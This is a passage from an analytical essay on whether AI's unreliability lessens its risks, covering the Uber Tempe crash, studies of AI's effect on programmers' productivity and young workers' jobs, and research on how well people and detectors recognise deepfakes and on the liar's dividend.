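Premise 3 of the argument from failure, that the threat requires abilities AI lacks, is much harder to defend for disruption than for takeover. An AI would have to act dependably for weeks against people who were fighting back to seize control, but disrupting a workplace only requires that someone deploy it, which people may do before it works well. Some critics therefore treat AI's unreliability as the danger rather than as a reason to dismiss the warnings.

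### Giving authority to systems that make mistakes

An October 2026 column on the South African technology site ITWeb argues that an unreliable system can cause major harm if people give it access and authority and don't supervise it enough. The columnist dislikes the phrase "gone rogue" because people chose the system's permissions and the phrase makes it harder to see who is responsible.

In Random Lengths News the same month, the media scholar Nolan Higdon says that AI is not intelligent and that the danger comes from letting it make decisions that intelligent people used to make. In one of his examples, a con artist pretended to play for the San Francisco 49ers, and a search engine's AI confirmed the story because he had spread it across the internet. His gravest example is weaker because he offers only that a US missile strike that killed more than 100 girls at an Iranian school is "widely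 believed" to have resulted from an AI error, which does not establish the cause.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (March 2026), Marcus says he thinks that people who warned of imminent superintelligence helped convince governments that language models were vital. Governments then began using the models in war, where an error could escalate a conflict by accident. Such an escalation is a forecast, and Marcus gives no example of one. Governments might also have wanted the technology without the warnings. The essay shows how the same failures can support both calm and alarm. Marcus lists illegal chess moves and miscounted letters as reasons to doubt that human-level AI is two or three years away, and he cites unreliability again as the reason to fear military use.

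The harm depends on how people use a system as well as on how often it errs. If it makes *N* decisions, gets a share *e* of them wrong, and people catch a share *k* of the errors, then

uncaught errors = *N* × *e* × (1 − *k*)

Harm from an AI system can grow even as the system improves, because people may rely on it more and check it less. In a hypothetical example, a system makes 10,000 decisions a year with a 5% error rate, and its supervisors catch 90% of the errors, leaving 50 uncaught. A better version errs only 1% of the time, so its owners trust it with a million decisions a year and check less carefully. They catch half the errors, leaving 5,000 uncaught.

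The formula also weakens the critics' case, because a system so bad that nobody uses it does no harm. Higdon himself says that 95% of AI pilot projects fail to save money or outperform people, and companies will presumably drop most of those. The errors to worry about are the ones that a system's owner doesn't notice, or that harm someone else instead.

### A death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published a report on the crash the following year.

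The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. At that speed, a car can stop in roughly 30 metres. But the software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car. The software's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software identified an emergency, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to prevent false alarms.

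Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one. That person was looking at her phone. The board named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing factor.

The software was more dangerous because it failed at something almost any attentive driver can do. The case does not show that self-driving cars are worse than human drivers, who also kill people through inattention. It also involved one car, and a much larger disaster would require a system with authority over much more, or many copies making the same mistake. Shared mistakes are a particular concern with software because a programming fault, unlike a driver's lapse, is present in every car that runs the same version.

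### Why test scores don't predict job losses

The economist Daron Acemoglu uses the term "so-so automation" for replacing workers with a machine that saves the company money but is no better at the job. Michigan Public's *10 reasons why AI may be overrated*, an NPR article from 2024, gives self-checkout tills and customer-service chatbots as examples, which often shift work to the customer. If a chatbot can settle 60% of a company's enquiries and the rest take as long as before, the company needs 60% fewer staff to answer enquiries, even though the chatbot could not do any one employee's whole job.

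AI can also be used extensively in a job without replacing the people who do it. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals are still hiring radiologists. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than when Hinton spoke, and that they used AI extensively. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

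Programs learned to match radiologists at finding particular conditions in scans. But radiologists also advise other doctors, deal with unusual cases and take legal responsibility for the result. Faster reading can also increase demand. If reading scans takes 40% of a radiologist's time and AI halves that time, each patient takes 20% less of the radiologist's time. But if doctors then order 25% more scans, the hospital needs as many radiologists as before.

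Some forecasts of disruption fail because the tool doesn't work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu. That supports premise 3 for the jobs in question at that time. On the other side, people who infer disruption from an AI's success at a test make Hinton's mistake.

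### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, offer a general explanation for such delays in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change the economy profoundly, but over decades. In a later guide to the essay in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they say they do not expect AI's abilities to stop improving. They think neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. Their case for slow disruption is therefore quite different from the argument from failure.

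They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation, illustrates them with software:

1. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model.
2. Companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor.
3. Early users learn what to do with it, such as making simple apps for themselves.
4. Organisations and laws adapt, until perhaps everyone has software made for them personally.

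Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Turning a method into a product is slow when developers can learn only from real use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero, which surpassed every human chess player after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which still could not take passengers on freeways or in snow after about 20 years of development. Products also have to be dependable. The Berkman Klein Center reports that Narayanan, Kapoor and others have written a paper proposing to measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

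Users change their habits slowly. For nearly a year after reasoning models came out, hardly any ChatGPT users tried one. That changed when GPT-5 began switching to reasoning automatically. Institutions can be slower still. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the cost. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged the factory floor around many small motors.

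The main reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to make the supposed limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the limits lie outside the AI, so a better design cannot remove them. They are right about some limits, since a drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however clever the analyst is. But a new company built around AI has no existing operations to reorganize, and it may take customers from companies that adapt slowly.

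Another reply, made by oliviahelens in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), is that generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer did. Narayanan and Kapoor had addressed this in their original essay, noting that about 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That was a good answer in 2025, but the figures are now more than two years old. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also argues that a change can be slow and still be unlike anything earlier technologies caused.

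Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was better than professional fundraisers at raising donations, but giving away a few pence is just slightly against a donor's interests, so the result is only weak evidence against the prediction.

A slow overall effect also does not make harm safe to ignore. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, the essay's argument does not extend to laws about existing problems, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

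### Code written and software shipped

Programming is the best place to test these ideas, because AI is unusually good at it and every stage of the work leaves a record. The most careful early experiment, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

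The participants were experts working on large programs they knew very well, with the tools of early 2025, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalising to other settings or later models. The gap between what participants believed and what was measured is probably the more lasting lesson, and it is a reason to be wary of a May 2026 survey by METR, which ran the trial. The median respondent to that survey reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of AI's value than any other group surveyed.

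From August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial this time took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the newcomers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR calls the data unreliable because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. AI would probably have helped most with those tasks, so the true time saving is likely to be larger.

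He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure was pull requests, sets of proposed changes that colleagues check before adding them to a program. Active programmers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Comparing each programmer with colleagues in the same months, He and colleagues attribute a smaller, roughly 1.46-fold increase to AI. The company set no limit on AI use, so they consider their results an upper bound for the industry. They did not measure what the extra code was worth.

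The programmers who review code could not keep up. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reversals and follow-up fixes did not become more common, which is reassuring, though these measures miss many kinds of fault. In the earlier formula, *N* has gone up and human checking has gone down, so the result depends on how well the automated reviewers catch errors.

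Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers and compared those who adopted AI with similar programmers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to independent agents, programmers saved 180% more changes to their code. But they worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more versions of their software. The number of new apps grew in most of the four app marketplaces in the study, but total use of new apps did not grow in any of them.

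They explain this by human bottlenecks, and estimate that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simplified version of their model has one human stage and gives code and human effort equal weight:

output = (½ × *c*^(−3) + ½ × *h*^(−3))^(−1/3)

Here *c* is the amount of code and *h* is the human effort spent on testing and releasing it, and both start at 1. If *c* rises to 2.8 and *h* stays the same, output grows by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%. To increase output much further, a company would also have to automate testing and release, or skip some of that work.

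The study was not a randomised trial and leaves out most of the software companies write for their own use. But it helps explain how programmers can truthfully say AI has transformed their work while their customers notice little difference.

### Young workers' jobs

The strongest sign of disruption in employment is among people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month, and rank occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks AI could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89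 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

Older workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of mass job losses. Employment rose by 6% across the sample and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The falls in young people's employment are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

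Young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI has fallen 18 percentage points behind that in the least exposed fifth, but causes other than AI are possible. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026), though allowing for an occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes the gap. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap shrinks to 9 points. When they also include interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points and no longer statistically significant. The two groups of occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

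The education result may mean that something other than AI has hurt young graduates, or it may hide part of AI's effect, since graduates tend to do the work that AI does best. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other US and UK studies have similar findings about hiring. Those findings make it less likely that the gap is a quirk of the ADP data, but they don't show what caused it.

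### The size and speed of disruption so far

Even if AI caused the whole decline in exposed jobs, the total loss would be small. The decline lowered employment among 22- to 25-year-olds by about 6 percentage points, and they make up less than a tenth of the sample, so it amounts to less than 0.6% of all the jobs in it. Many of those young people also found other work. But the change is large for someone trying to start a career in software or customer service, and it has happened in less than four years.

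The NPR article reports that in 2024 Acemoglu forecast that AI would affect less than 5% of the economy's tasks within ten years and add at most about 1.5% to GDP. The first figure, which relied partly on the limits of models at the time, now looks too low. His modest GDP figure is harder to fault, given how little of the extra code reaches users. The evidence so far suggests that AI is rapidly changing how some people work, and possibly who gets hired, but only slowly changing what the economy produces. Most of this evidence predates the strongest models of late 2026.

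Premise 3 therefore fails for disruption as a whole, though unreliability slows disruption wherever people have to check the work. Employers can remove that delay by checking less. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated review became more common than human review within months of the order to double output.

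## Whether people can recognise deepfakes

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording that someone has made or altered with AI to show a person doing or saying something they did not. The software company that let automated reviewers replace human ones chose to check less, but the job of spotting deepfakes falls to members of the public, who may give a clip a few seconds and have no reason to suspect it. Even Borella and Ball count deepfakes among AI's real dangers. A generator can deceive people without being able to reason or plan, so if people can't tell deepfakes from real recordings, anyone who dismisses AI because of its mistakes is underrating it.

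### How the generators work

The name "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who, in late 2017, posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped into them. The software trained one network, the encoder, to compress pictures of two people's faces into numbers that captured expression and angle. A separate decoder for each person learned to rebuild that person's face from the numbers. Running one person's numbers through the other's decoder produced the swap. Each pair of faces required hundreds of photographs and many hours of computing.

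Most current image and video generators use a method called diffusion. Developers take a real clip and mix it with random noise:

noisy clip = √*a* × clip + √(1 − *a*) × noise

The clip is untouched when *a* is 1 and is pure noise when *a* is 0. The network receives the noisy clip and a caption, and estimates the noise. The training error is the average squared difference between this estimate and the noise that the developers added. To make a new clip, software starts with pure noise and uses the network to remove a little at a time, guided by the user's description. Video networks process many frames together so that a face stays the same from frame to frame.

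Voice cloning works much like the older face swaps. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) explains that an encoder turns a recording into a representation of the speaker's tone, accent and rhythm, and a decoder applies it to new words.

The diffusion penalty measures how closely a video resembles real footage, not whether the scene took place. A video generator may model gravity no better than the network that forecast orbits without learning Newton's law, and still convince viewers if falling objects look right. The person making the fake can also discard the failures. If one clip in ten is convincing, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one convincing clip.

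Deepfakes have become fast and cheap to make. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) cites a generator that makes five seconds of video in two seconds on a single specialised chip, and describes how Google's Veo 3 adds background sound and speech that matches the speaker's lips. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make (Brennan Center, *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression*, 2024).

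### Tests of viewers and listeners

*As good as chance*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Diel and colleagues, pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Overall accuracy was 55.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 62%, so the data were compatible with guessing. Accuracy was 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text, all measured on deepfakes from generators that are now old.

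*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the recent experiments on current AI video. In November 2025, 973 US adults each watched 18 silent clips, half of them real and half made by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. The clips showed everyday scenes, so few would count as deepfakes in the strict sense. Participants were right 62.5% of the time and were about equally good at recognising AI clips and real ones.

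Participants had little sense of how accurate they were. The least accurate quarter were right 45% of the time but felt 62% certain on average. The most accurate quarter were right 82% of the time but felt only 67% certain.

Sarfraz and colleagues found a similar average, 60%, among 87 people who each judged 36 silent clips. Participants recognised 79% of the clips that a generator had animated from a still picture, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description. Each of these percentages is based on six clips, and the techniques used different generators, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The 43% still suggests that people do worse than chance at recognising some of the best fakes.

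People have done better in other tests. In *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), 36 observers reliably picked out the AI-made clip when they could compare it with a real one. That is easier than spotting a deepfake on social media, where people see one clip at a time and have nothing to compare it with.

Cloned voices are at least as hard to recognise. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, copied the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, the service behind the Biden call. When listeners heard a real recording and then a clone of the same speaker, they judged the two voices to be the same person's about 80% of the time. A second group, who knew that some voices were artificial, correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. They did better with longer clips. Most clips lasted only a few seconds, so people may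 do better with a call as long as the Biden one, which lasted 40 seconds.

In one experiment in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), 50 listeners judged 58% of clones and 62% of real voices to be human, which was not a significant difference. However, the researchers had removed the breaths and hesitations from every recording, which may have made the real speakers sound less human.

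Training, AI support and similar help improve detection a little, but the meta-analysis still found only 65% accuracy in experiments that provided such help.

### Two kinds of mistake

A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between believing a fake and rejecting a real recording. The clearest example is in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, for which Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game where 1,768 people judged whether voice clips were real. They compared the results with those of a similar game from 2021. The table shows what would happen if listeners with those error rates heard 100 fake clips and 100 real ones. The last two rows are for imaginary listeners who give the same answer every time.

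| Listener | Fakes believed | Real clips rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players in 2021 | 27 | 27 | 73% |
| Players in 2026 | 29 | 36 | 68% |
| Believes everything | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Doubts everything | 0 | 100 | 50% |

Players' accuracy fell almost entirely because they mistook more real speech for fake. They caught nearly as many fakes as before.

Müller and Choong attribute this to growing distrust. They may be right, but the players were volunteers, and the real clips came from different collections in the two years. Lavan and colleagues' experiments suggest another cause. Listeners judged 81% of real voices to be human when the fakes were fairly obvious, but only 62% of the same recordings when the fakes were clones. Better fakes can therefore make real voices harder to recognise even if people have not become more distrustful in general.

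*Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, a study of 96 videos, found a different pattern. Paid online workers rarely rejected real videos but missed many manipulated ones.

Rejecting real material matters more outside the laboratory, where fakes are presumably less than half of what people see or hear. If 20 clips in 1,000 were fake, listeners with the 2026 error rates would catch 14 of the fakes and reject 352 real clips, so 96% of the clips they called fake would be real. They would judge 64% of all clips correctly, while a listener who believed every clip would judge 98% correctly but catch no fakes.

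### How well machines detect fakes

Software does much better than people in some tests. Müller and Choong's own detector was right 94.5% of the time on the clips in their game. Its accuracy fell to about 84% on voices from one of the newer types of generator, and they note that detectors often fail on generators they weren't trained on. Müller works for Resemble AI, which sells voice technology. But in *FakeParts* (2025), a test that included videos with only one part altered, 80 people averaged 75.3%, better than every automated detector.

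Detectors also label real images as AI-made. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five tools for the ratings company NewsGuard. On average, the tools mislabelled 13.3% of authentic images, and the worst mislabelled 40%. If 20 images in 1,000 were fake, a tool with the average error rate would wrongly flag about 130 real images and catch at most 20 fakes.

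Companies that sell protection against deepfakes publish more dramatic figures, which deserve some suspicion because fear helps their sales. Ceartas' *Deepfake Detection Benchmark (Quarterly)* claims that free detectors score 97% in the laboratory but 57% in real use, and that commercial ones score 83%. In CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* (2026), the security company Doppel claims that only 8% of people in a test realised an AI agent was calling them. CBS News presents this as the share of people who can recognise an audio deepfake, but people who didn't suspect the caller might still have recognised a fake if asked.

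General chatbots are a poor substitute for a specialised detector. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes tests of popular AI tools that he and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. Every tool they asked for deceptive election material produced something convincing, such as a picture of someone stuffing a stack of postal ballots into a drop box. When the researchers then asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic, most answered wrongly, even about images they had made themselves.

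The same chatbots did well with text. All six that the researchers tested on false claims about elections consistently declined to endorse them, though their replies contained some factual errors.

A chatbot can't recognise its own work because making an image and judging one are separate tasks. It keeps no list of the images it has made for every user, so it has to look for visible flaws, and developers have trained the generator to leave as few as possible. A critic could fairly count this among AI's failures, but it makes AI more harmful, because people who are unsure about a picture may ask a chatbot. NDTV's *When AI tries to identify AI* describes a case from the Philippines, where people searching for a former lawmaker asked Google's AI mode about a picture that seemed to show him in Portugal. It classified the picture as authentic, although someone had made it with Google's own AI.

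### Watermarks and provenance records

A more promising approach is for AI generators to mark the content they make, so that nobody has to look for flaws. A visible watermark is a logo or label on the image. An invisible one, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern of tiny changes that people can't see but matching software can detect. A provenance record is data attached to a file that describes how it was made and edited. The best-known standard for these records, Content Credentials, comes from the industry group C2PA. The software that creates the file adds a digital signature, which no longer matches if anyone later changes the picture or the record.

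Visible watermarks, provenance records and invisible watermarks can all fail. *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026) removed Veo 3.1's visible watermarks by cropping the videos. A screenshot doesn't keep the original file's provenance record. Invisible watermarks are harder to remove, but anyone checking for them needs the right software for each one, and people can run freely available generators with the watermark switched off.

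The presence of a watermark is therefore much better evidence than its absence. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 clips are fake and 120 of those carry a watermark that software can detect. The software would identify those 120 with near certainty, but the 880 unmarked clips would include 80 fakes, or 9%. Those 80 would probably include most of the clips made to deceive. A CNET review, reposted as *Gemini's AI image detector only scratches the surface*, praises the SynthID check but calls a chatbot's opinion of an image without a watermark almost worthless.

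Governments have started to require developers to mark AI-made media. Since 2 August 2026, California has required large AI developers to attach machine-readable disclosures to AI-made images, video and audio, and to offer the public a detection tool, according to Compliance Week. Compliance has been patchy. Compliance Week reports that Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined 13 companies and found that several had no such tool. Meta helps to run C2PA, which develops the Content Credentials standard, but Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* found that Meta's generator did not seem to add these credentials.

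The Brennan Center's repeat tests in October 2026 had mixed results. Chatbots still failed to spot AI-made images. Gemini, which had put a visible watermark on its pictures in the spring, no longer did. But ChatGPT, which in the earlier tests had removed a "fictional" watermark from a fake government memo on request, now drew cartoons instead of realistic fakes. That change suggests companies can stop some deepfakes from being made, at least by people who use the big commercial products.

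### Judging by source and context

These results may matter less than they seem to if people judge a clip mainly by its source and whether it makes sense. The experiments provide little evidence about that, because most of them used strangers' voices or silent clips without captions. Barrington and colleagues mention a study of political speeches in which people distinguished real from fabricated ones at least 80% of the time. They point out that most listeners are familiar with politicians' voices and what they usually say. Context therefore probably helps when the subject is famous.

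The experiments also make the task easier by telling participants that some clips are fake. Doppel may have a stake in its 8% figure, but its test was closer to ordinary life, since apparently nobody had warned the people who answered the phone.

Real images and videos can also mislead when they are used out of context, which Indicator's *How good are generalist AI tools at identifying public figures in videos* calls a dominant form of misinformation. If someone posts footage of an old flood as today's news, even a perfect deepfake detector would pass it, because the footage is unaltered. This supports the view that source and context matter most, but it also shows that people often misjudge them.

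Deceivers can fake the source too, for example by cloning a voice, which people use to tell who is calling. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and had tried to place almost 100 of their stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. According to Ahmed, real outlets published some of this work, so a reader who trusted a familiar local paper could still have been deceived.

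The best defence against a cloned voice is to hang up and ring the person back on a known number, as an expert from the identity-checking company Veriff advises in the CBS News report. This works however good the clone is, but only when there is someone to ring. In Texas, an AI-manipulated video seemed to show a former student accusing the Senate candidate James Talarico of sexual misconduct, and most viewers had no way to contact the accuser or know how she normally spoke. Even a known source may not convince everyone. After rumours that Senator Mitch McConnell had died, some internet users suggested that an authentic photograph of him in hospital with his wife had been manipulated.

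## Whether deepfakes erode belief in what is real

Most warnings about deepfakes describe people believing fakes, but the people who doubted the photograph of Mitch McConnell rejected a real image. The warnings include at least three claims: that people will believe fakes, stop believing real evidence, and stop caring which is which. Each could be true without the others. For example, people might refuse to accept any recording as proof even in a country where nobody had ever fallen for a fake.

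Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) note in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* that many researchers expect fake video to deceive people more effectively than fake text, because people are used to trusting their eyes and ears.

People can doubt real evidence just because they know that good fakes exist, even if nobody has made a fake. In 2019, the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron gave the name "liar's dividend" to the benefit that a guilty person gains from this knowledge. Someone caught by a real recording can call it a deepfake, and the more people have heard about deepfakes, the more believable the excuse becomes.

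Indifference would probably take longer to develop. Vaccari and Chadwick, who study political communication, describe a spiral in which fabricated content makes people uncertain, then distrustful, then cynical. Cynical people take less care over what they share, which puts more fabricated content in front of others.

### How viewers react to a fake

In an experiment published in 2020, Vaccari and Chadwick showed 2,005 British adults one of three versions of a video in which Barack Obama seems to insult Donald Trump with a crude word. Two versions, 4 and 26 seconds long, ended with the insult. The full video went on to reveal that the comedian Jordan Peele was doing the voice. Participants then said whether Obama had ever called Trump that word.

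Between 15% and 17% said yes whichever version they had watched, so cutting the reveal did not deceive more people, but it did leave more of them unsure. About 36% of those who saw a shortened clip answered "I don't know", compared with 27.5% of those who saw the reveal.

People who were unsure also reported less trust in news on social media. This is the best-known evidence that deepfakes damage trust, but the effect was tiny. A shortened clip made uncertainty 8.5 percentage points more likely, and uncertain people scored 0.175 points lower on a trust question with four possible answers. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.015 points. The clips had no other detectable effect on trust. No group watched an unrelated video, so the fake may not have created the extra uncertainty. The reveal may instead have removed uncertainty people already had.

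A deepfake can hurt its target even when viewers realise it is fake. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes an experiment that Michael Hameleers and colleagues ran in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The American fake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. Viewers found it far less believable than a genuine speech, yet their opinion of her fell, especially among her supporters. A fact-check made people believe the video even less but did not restore her reputation. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week, and nobody's views on the riot changed noticeably.

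Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether labelling a deepfake stops it from influencing viewers. In their largest experiment, 275 Americans watched what looked like secret footage of a local official, John Carter, admitting that he had taken a bribe. Some saw a deepfake, and others saw a real recording of an actor performing the same script. The table shows how many judged Carter guilty and gave the video as a reason.

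| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| "Be aware of the existence of deepfake videos" | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| This video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake" | 47.1% | 65.8% |

In a comparison group that could not hear the confession over background noise, only 10.4% judged Carter guilty on the basis of the video. The specific warning therefore removed about half of the deepfake's influence. In two other experiments, one of them about a vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat, 53% and 56% of the people who received this warning still relied on the fake. Even among those who said they knew the video was fake, about half relied on it.

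These percentages would probably be lower outside the laboratory. Carter is fictional, and someone who watches him confess may reasonably assume that he is meant to be guilty in the story. Clark and Lewandowsky say they cannot rule out such explanations. The groups in the table were also small, with 34 to 40 people each, so the 47.1% could easily be 15 points too high or too low.

Giving viewers further reasons for doubt may not help much either. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* states its main result in its title and used a fake video of a witness accusing someone of a crime. The AI-manipulated accusation against Texas Senate candidate James Talarico was a video of this type.

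It is not clear that video is worse than older kinds of misinformation. Ching and colleagues found 22 studies, published up to April 2024, of how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories and behaviour. Only six compared deepfakes with other kinds of misinformation. In two of those, people rated the deepfakes as more credible, but the other four found no advantage over text. None of the 22 studies tested whether the effects lasted.

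A later experiment with 443 people, *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), compared homemade political deepfakes with fake audio and plain text. The deepfakes planted false memories of invented scandals and in some cases reduced people's stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%. But they were not consistently more effective than text.

### The liar's dividend

Warning people about deepfakes can make real recordings less convincing. In the bribery experiment, a general reminder that deepfakes exist did not make viewers more likely to say that the real video of Carter was fake, but it did make them less sure of his guilt. Their average rating fell from 2.18 to 1.49 on a scale from −3 to 3.

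*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a problem in probability. In a simple version, a viewer cannot tell real recordings from fakes by looking at them, and believes that a share *f* of all recordings are fake. A share *s* of the real ones carry a digital signature that proves where they came from, and no fakes do. The viewer should then think that an unsigned recording is fake with probability

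P(fake | unsigned) = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *s*))

If 10% of recordings are fake and none are signed, the chance that an unsigned recording is fake is 10%, and a politician who dismisses a real one as fake will convince few people. If 90% of real recordings are signed and no fakes are, that chance rises to 53%. Signatures protect the recordings that have them but make the rest easier to deny. A villager who films soldiers on an old phone that can't sign recordings would be worse off than before.

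The formula uses the viewer's estimate of the share of fakes, which may be far higher than the true share. Loud warnings about deepfakes can therefore increase the liar's dividend even if fakes remain rare.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) directly measured how much politicians benefit from dismissing real scandals as fake. In five experiments between 2021 and 2022, more than 15,000 US adults read a transcript or watched footage of one of four real scandals in which a politician had said something offensive. They then saw a response in which the politician falsely claimed that the story or video was fake. In some versions the politician also said that nobody can know what is true any more, and in others the politician blamed a smear by opponents.

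Falsely calling a written report fake reduced opposition to the politician. In the first experiment, 44% of participants opposed a politician who stayed silent, but only 32% to 34% opposed one who called the report fake. The lie also worked better than an apology, and it won over some supporters of the other party, so it did more than give loyal voters an excuse. In the one experiment with a clear question about belief, the lie reduced the share who thought the politician had really made the remark from 44% to about 35%.

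Schiff and colleagues tested the two responses in two experiments, and falsely calling a real video fake brought no significant gain in three of the four tests. The exception was a modest gain from blaming opponents in November 2022. The researchers suggest that more people had heard of deepfakes by then, or that feelings were running high just after an election. The false claims also did not generally reduce trust in the media.

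Denials of video footage failed in 2022, but they may not fail in 2026. Viewers probably rejected them because they thought convincing video was hard to fake. People now do only slightly better than chance at identifying AI-made clips, and many have made such clips themselves. Repeating the experiment with today's viewers would show whether they still reject the denials.

Politicians also made these denials before deepfakes were common. In 2017, the American mayor Jim Fouts called tapes of himself making derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts confirmed they were authentic. AI has since made the excuse more plausible.

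People can doubt a real video even when nobody guilty is trying to discredit it. In January 2021, some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that the video in which he conceded the election was a deepfake, although he had posted it himself. Schiff and colleagues note that in Gabon, an allegation that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped set off a failed military coup.

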